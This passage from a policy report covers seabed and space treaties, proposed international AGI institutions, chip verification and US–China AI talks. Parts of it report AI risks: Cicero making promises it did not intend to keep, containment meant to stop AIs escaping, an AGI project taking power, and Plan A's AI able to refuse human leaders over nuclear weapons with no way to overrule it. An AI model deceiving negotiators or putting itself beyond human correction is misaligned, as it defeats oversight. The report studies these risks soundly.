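In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the deep ocean floor held enormous riches, citing an estimate that the Pacific seabed contained enough manganese for 400,000 years. He wanted governments to agree on how to share this wealth before the countries with the best technology could claim it. In 1970 the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against.

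Governments spent most of the next twelve years arguing over who would control the mining. Developing countries wanted an international authority with its own mining company, which private firms would have to supply with technology. Countries that mined the same metals on land saw abundance as a threat because new supplies would lower prices, so they wanted limits on seabed production. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) largely met these demands, and President Reagan refused to sign it.

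In 1994, governments dropped the compulsory technology transfers and production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the governing council of the new International Seabed Authority if it joined. President Clinton signed the revised terms, but the Senate has never voted on them. Forethought tentatively blames the lack of weighted voting for keeping the United States out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 1994 terms let small groups of countries with a special interest in seabed minerals block the council's decisions, and the American government was satisfied with those terms.

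The Authority now has more than 170 members, including China and Russia, and has issued contracts for exploration. But its members have not agreed on rules for mining, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the talks will continue into 2027. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining could do. Some delegates also expect little money to share. If the Authority earned $100 million a year, an equal split would give each member less than $600,000, before any compensation for countries that mine on land.

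In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 US law. *Executive Order 14285* (2025) calls for action to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. It also asks officials to study whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits would be feasible. So the American government had not ruled out sharing the proceeds, but it was no longer willing to wait for the Authority's permission to mine.

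The main applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority, while its American subsidiary has applied to the US government. When the Authority began investigating whether contractors were breaking its rules, the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought before the tribunal's seabed chamber. In July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) criticises the Authority's council for nevertheless extending one subsidiary's exploration contract.

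The American process went ahead. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), conservation groups sued in September after officials certified the company's exploration application without releasing the relevant documents. The company said in November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

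The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. The Authority's members support its exclusive right to regulate mining, but in July they could not agree whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on unapproved mining. That month they also elected Italy to the council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States ever joined.

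### Outer space

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while they were still racing to the Moon. The treaty bans territorial claims in space and nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither side could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each benefited from a guarantee that the other could not claim it. Both also gave up little, because nobody could yet mine or settle the Moon. This supports Moorhouse's advice to agree on shares before anyone knows who will win.

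But the two countries could agree early partly because they left open the hardest question, which was who could own resources extracted in space. A second treaty, in 1979, declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but none of the United States, Russia and China has joined it. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own what they extract in space. The United States has since persuaded more than fifty countries to sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that treats such mining as lawful, while China and Russia plan a lunar base of their own.

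The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also under strain. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What became cheap or plentiful | Depth achieved | Did the main rivals join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | Substitutes for CFCs, mostly after the first agreement | High: a complete phase-out | Yes |
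| **Kyoto and Paris** | Solar power, mostly after Kyoto | Moderate under Kyoto, low under Paris | China joined both, but had no limits under Kyoto; the United States never joined Kyoto and has left Paris |
| **Marshall aid** | American money and goods | Moderate: freer trade, but decisions by unanimity | No, the Soviet Union refused |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Civilian nuclear technology | High for most countries, low for the five nuclear powers | Yes, though China waited until 1992 |
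| **Intelsat** | Satellite communication | Moderate: shared ownership and weighted votes | No, the Soviet Union stayed outside |
| **Seabed** | Expected mineral wealth | High on paper, but still no mining rules | China and Russia joined, but the United States did not |
| **Outer Space Treaty** | Expected access to space | Low: mostly bans on things nobody could yet do | Yes |

Rival great powers joined and kept to the same agreements mainly when they did not have to give up anything they could soon use against each other. CFCs had little military value, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, and nobody could yet exploit the Moon. When a rich country paid for cooperation or shared its technology on its own terms, it attracted allies and clients but not its main rival.

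Lower costs helped most when governments already feared a common danger, as they did after the discovery of the ozone hole. Companies could make money from substitutes for CFCs, and rich countries could afford to pay for poorer ones to switch. Cheap solar power reduced emissions without making governments more willing to accept binding limits, and cheap communication left Intelsat with little to do.

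Seven cases can't settle the question, especially since fear, money and American power also affected most of them. Someone who believes abundance makes agreement easier could also object that none of the cases involved enough plenty to change what governments wanted. The seabed case comes closest to answering that objection, because delegates in the 1970s had heard that the supply would last 400,000 years and still fought over who would control it.

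## What institutions are proposed for a world with advanced AI, and how far have governments gone?

Researchers have designed several institutions to govern the development of advanced AI, and some of the designs include treaty text. Governments have agreed on much less. By December 2026 the United States and China had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how powerful its AI systems may become.

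### Four designs

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a project led by the United States and its allies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead proposes letting investors everywhere buy shares in AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors, recommends "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The strictest of these proposals comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

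| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The United States and eight allies, then others | Anyone who buys shares | The United States and China, then other countries with large AI programmes or chip industries | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible |
| **Who decides** | Weighted votes, 52% of them American | Shareholders and the company's home government | Each government regulates its own companies within common limits | A council that starts with only the United States and China |
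| **Main powers** | Builds AGI and approves other very large training runs | Those of an ordinary company | Inspects data centres and caps AI capabilities | Bans large training runs and some research |
| **Enforcement** | Exclusion from AI trade, and switches that shut down data centres | National courts and regulators | Mutual inspection, and the ability to destroy each other's computing power | Inspection, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects |
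| **The gains** | Profits for investors, with 10% of the equity for countries that follow the rules | Profits for shareholders, after tax | Access to AI and a share of the wealth for all members | Today's AI stays in use, but further gains have to wait |
| **Main inducement** | Shared gains and fear of exclusion | Shared gains | Fear of catastrophe first, shared gains later | Fear of catastrophe |

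### An American-led project

The founding members MacAskill proposes are the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

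Companies would build the AI under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place, and members would need its approval for any other run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile because a project with a large lead could slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time.

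The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should have or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15%, so the founders together would have 67%, just enough to meet the vote threshold. Any four of the eight could also block a major decision.

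Without the condition about founders, the United States could become able to make major decisions alone. Outside investors could buy another 23% of the equity, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining 77% counted, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 68%. That would be enough for major decisions under a rule that counted only votes, which is the rule in MacAskill's draft treaty.

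MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the trained models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. American forces could still try to disable the shutdown switches in the United States, so the other founders might have to act very quickly.

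Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. They would receive limited access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the total equity.

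That is a small share, but under Drexler's model China might accept it. If the project's profits made up nearly all of an economy of 1,000 units, and China has 0.5 units today, its 0.9% would be 9 units, 18 times what it has now. With logarithmic utility, China should prefer that to racing for everything if its chance of winning is below 38%. But the United States would have 520 units, 58 times as much as China, and China would have to rely on the promise about sovereignty.

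MacAskill considers two situations in which the United States might join an international AI project. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, the main attraction is sharing the cost. If they expect an economy that doubles every year, they have much more to gain, but other countries have much more to fear from a purely American project and might withhold chipmaking machines or even threaten to attack data centres. The prospect of abundance would then strengthen the institution partly by making threats against the United States more believable. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second situation, but that the first situation is more likely to occur. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong.

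### Shares for everyone

Bostrom proposes that private companies go on developing AGI under the laws of their home countries, while governments, pension funds and individuals anywhere can buy their shares. This would need no treaty. A Chinese pension fund with a large holding in an American AI company would profit from that company's success, which would give China less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom also sees two checks on dangerous projects, because a project would go ahead only if both the company and its government wanted it.

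Foreign investors would depend on the home government's willingness to respect their property, a weakness of any insurance between rivals. People too poor to buy shares would get nothing unless their government bought some for them. Critics also object that the plan would endorse an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates stopped well short of confiscation.

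This design relies on abundance the most of the four. But if it worked, shared wealth would make a strong international body less necessary, whereas the fifth step of the argument is that shared wealth helps create one.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, presents its proposal as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, and the group says it would have come in 2030 without the deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities.

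In the mid-2030s, AI development would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would work on making superintelligence safe, in data centres built to stop them escaping. All AI research would be public, so dozens of companies around the world could catch up. Rodriguez and Cox stress that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single global regulator.

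American leaders agree to the deal out of fear, because they realise that they are losing control of events. China has similar worries, and an enforced tie suits it because it is behind. Alexander argues that abundance then makes the slower pace acceptable, since there is "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output roughly doubles every year even with the slowdown, a rate that would multiply it by 128 in seven years, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The US government pays every citizen an annual dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

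But Plan A does not expect this wealth to end the rivalry. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. China would still be in danger even though it would be about 1,000 times richer than at the start, as in Drexler's example. To prevent this, Plan A adds another strong institution, a system of special economic zones that all the parties monitor, and confines AI-driven growth to them.

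Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Alexander acknowledges that assumption, saying that the United States makes only good choices in the story while other countries behave as they normally would. Semafor compares the politics to a fairy tale.

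### Stopping before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and monitor runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

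Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, because it makes any limit on computing power less effective over time. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that takes 243 times as much computing to train today. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

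Scher and colleagues justify the agreement by the risk that AI will cause human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%. They argue that no government would accept such odds from any other technology. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up valuable uses of AI and the American lead. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, and those that refused might face sanctions. The restrictions would end once researchers had, among other things, a record of several years of success in making AI systems safe.

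Plan A and MIRI's agreement differ most over how long a deal can last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation. The AI Futures Project, in a passage quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, warns that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore want to use the time to build safer AI. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, so relying on them to solve the problem would be a gamble.

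MIRI would also stop dangerous research, while Plan A would publish it all so that no government or company could hide a breakthrough. Publication would make cheating easier to recognise but would also help anyone running a secret project.

### Can governments check what AI chips are doing?

All these designs except Bostrom's require governments to find AI chips and check how their owners use them. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, so new ones are easier to track. But the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that AI developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside checks.

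Large data centres are hard to hide. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several. The images can show that a site is growing, but not what its computers are calculating.

Alexander says Plan A's designers expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, using sales records and the size of the buildings that house them. That may be optimistic, since sales records would not show where China's smuggled chips went, though China would have some reason to declare them because it could then use them openly. Even if the designers met their target, 300,000 chips would be missing if the world had 20 million leading chips. DeepSeek trained one of its best models in 2024 on about 2,000. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to produce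 a decisive military advantage.

Inspectors also have to check activity without learning secrets. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston found a way to do this for nuclear warheads in 2014. When a beam of neutrons is sent through a warhead, the pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design. The owner therefore secretly preloads the detectors with counts that hide the pattern. If 300 neutrons would get through a genuine warhead at one point and 700 at another, the owner preloads 700 and 300, so that both detectors reach 1,000 and the inspector learns only that the warhead is genuine. A fake that let through 400 neutrons at the first point would give 1,100. The owner cannot cheat by loading false numbers, because the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on a warhead already known to be genuine. Researchers at Princeton showed in 2016 that the method could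 distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to data centres. Devices on the network record what the chips send and receive, and the owner commits to the records so that it cannot change them later. Inspectors pick some records at random, and computers with no outside connection repeat the calculations to see whether the results match the records, then wipe their memories. If 1% of the records were false, checking 500 would give a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 39%, so the inspectors would need a much larger sample.

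AI could do much of this work. It could compare shipping records with satellite pictures. It could also read a rival's secret code, report only whether the code broke the rules, and then have its memory of the code erased, which would ease Dafoe's worry that inspections may reveal too much.

The individual parts of a verification system are more advanced than the system as a whole. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment needs another one or two years of development, though he is not neutral, having recommended grants to groups working on it. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first, because remote methods are at an early stage. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*,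 calls for an independent team to attack the systems and publish every failure. Until that happens, a government would be relying for its security on a design that no one has made a determined effort to cheat.

### Could AI negotiate for governments?

AI might also ease Fearon's problem of private information. Suppose one country would pay up to 60 units for a concession and another would accept 50. Each may hide its limit and hold out for a better price until the talks fail. If an AI system had both figures, it could propose 55 without revealing either limit. It could do the same with military secrets, examining both countries' forces and reporting only which settlements would leave both better off than a war.

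Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in which more than 5,000 people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. The participants preferred group statements written by an AI system to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were strangers with little at stake and no reason to lie about what they wanted.

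An AI delegate might lie too. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Over 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, but other researchers later found cases in which it made promises it did not intend to keep. If rival governments shared an AI negotiator, each would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

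Plan A predicts that AI will help most once a deal is in force. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes its forecast that reliable lie detection would make cheating very hard, because an official who refused a test would need an excuse. In 2003 the US National Academies judged lie detectors too inaccurate for screening government employees, but present methods are a poor guide to how well future ones would work. Plan A also concedes that AI's ability to enforce agreements will be weak at the start, when the deal most needs it.

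### The first AGI project as a world government

Philosophers worried about world government long before AI. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single state ruling everyone would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a tyrannical world government could last much longer than past tyrannies, because no free country would be left to defeat it or show its subjects a better life.

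Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how an AI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board decides what the first AGI will be loyal to, and by default the board keeps the final say. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system far more capable than any rival's. It could use that system to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. This depends on whether the project needs outside help, how long AI keeps improving, and how fast, since competitors will catch up if progress is slow.

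Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. An international project is safer than a national one in that its members can resist if one of them turns authoritarian, but it leaves fewer powerful countries outside to restrain it. A project that included the whole chip supply chain might be the hardest to stop.

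Forethought's main remedy is to make the arrangement explicitly temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That would give people time to think, with AI's help, about what a good world government would be. But if superintelligence followed AGI within a year, the temporary board would be in charge for the whole period in which control of the world was most likely to shift. The United States gave up votes in Intelsat, but by then its partners could build their own satellites and rockets. Junior members of a superintelligence project would have no such alternative, so the promise to renegotiate depends on their power to shut the project down.

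If a country's votes grew with its population, it might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought would therefore fix each country's votes in advance, with more for larger countries. It acknowledges that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. The draft treaty also calls for limits on the AI's values so that it is not loyal to any one country or person.

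Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their proposed agreement would encourage tyranny. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and watch researchers, but argue that stopping the development of superintelligence is still safer, because on the present path between one and ten people might end up controlling it. That comparison is fair only if the United States and China would give up their new powers once the danger passed.

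Plan A would spread power among many countries and companies until about 2040, then give AI systems judged trustworthy the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People would go on making ordinary policy. If a president or party leader tried to launch nuclear missiles for no good reason, the AI would refuse. No existing institution has so much power over governments. If the AI were wrongly judged trustworthy, the mistake could be impossible to reverse, because nobody would have the means to overrule it.

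### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted an end to limits on chip exports. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

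Xi and Trump revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* reports that they agreed to start an official dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media attributed American interest to fear of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

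The main results came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and cover both risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel for AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build, but analysts told CBS News that such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

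Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on some guardrails but gave no details. They also discussed superintelligence without settling what it meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese account emphasised keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

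The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had made a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Without a text, nobody can say whether an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI counts as being involved. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the agreement has little depth so far, because neither side has to change anything.

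### The United Nations, China's organisation and the AI companies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI each year. The panel can assess evidence but not make rules, and it does not cover military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments. A few months earlier, an American official had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

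China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. The plan would give China a central role in setting international rules, but it includes no inspections of China's data centres like those in Plan A.

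The leaders of some AI companies now want stronger rules than the American government does. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline a law for the most advanced AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

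Amodei's law would apply in one country, so it would not create an international institution. But it could make one easier to build, because Plan A depends on national regulators with much the same powers. American companies would also find a waiting period easier to accept if China had one too and each country could check that the other was enforcing it.

### Do leaders talk about shared gains or shared danger?

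The steps so far between Washington and Beijing mostly address the dangers of AI. The incident channel, the military crisis communications and the understanding about human control are all meant to prevent accidents. Carnegie also bases its case for cooperation on danger, arguing that people could misuse a powerful model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. The two leaders do not seem equally worried, though. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more cautious.

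Chinese and American leaders address their talk of sharing AI's benefits mainly to other countries. China offers technology to developing countries, and the United States promotes its own AI abroad, partly to win influence. The September summit produced familiar trade gains for both countries, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. There is little sign that either government expects AI to make its share of the world's resources unimportant. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count those limits among the main threats to the improvement in relations.
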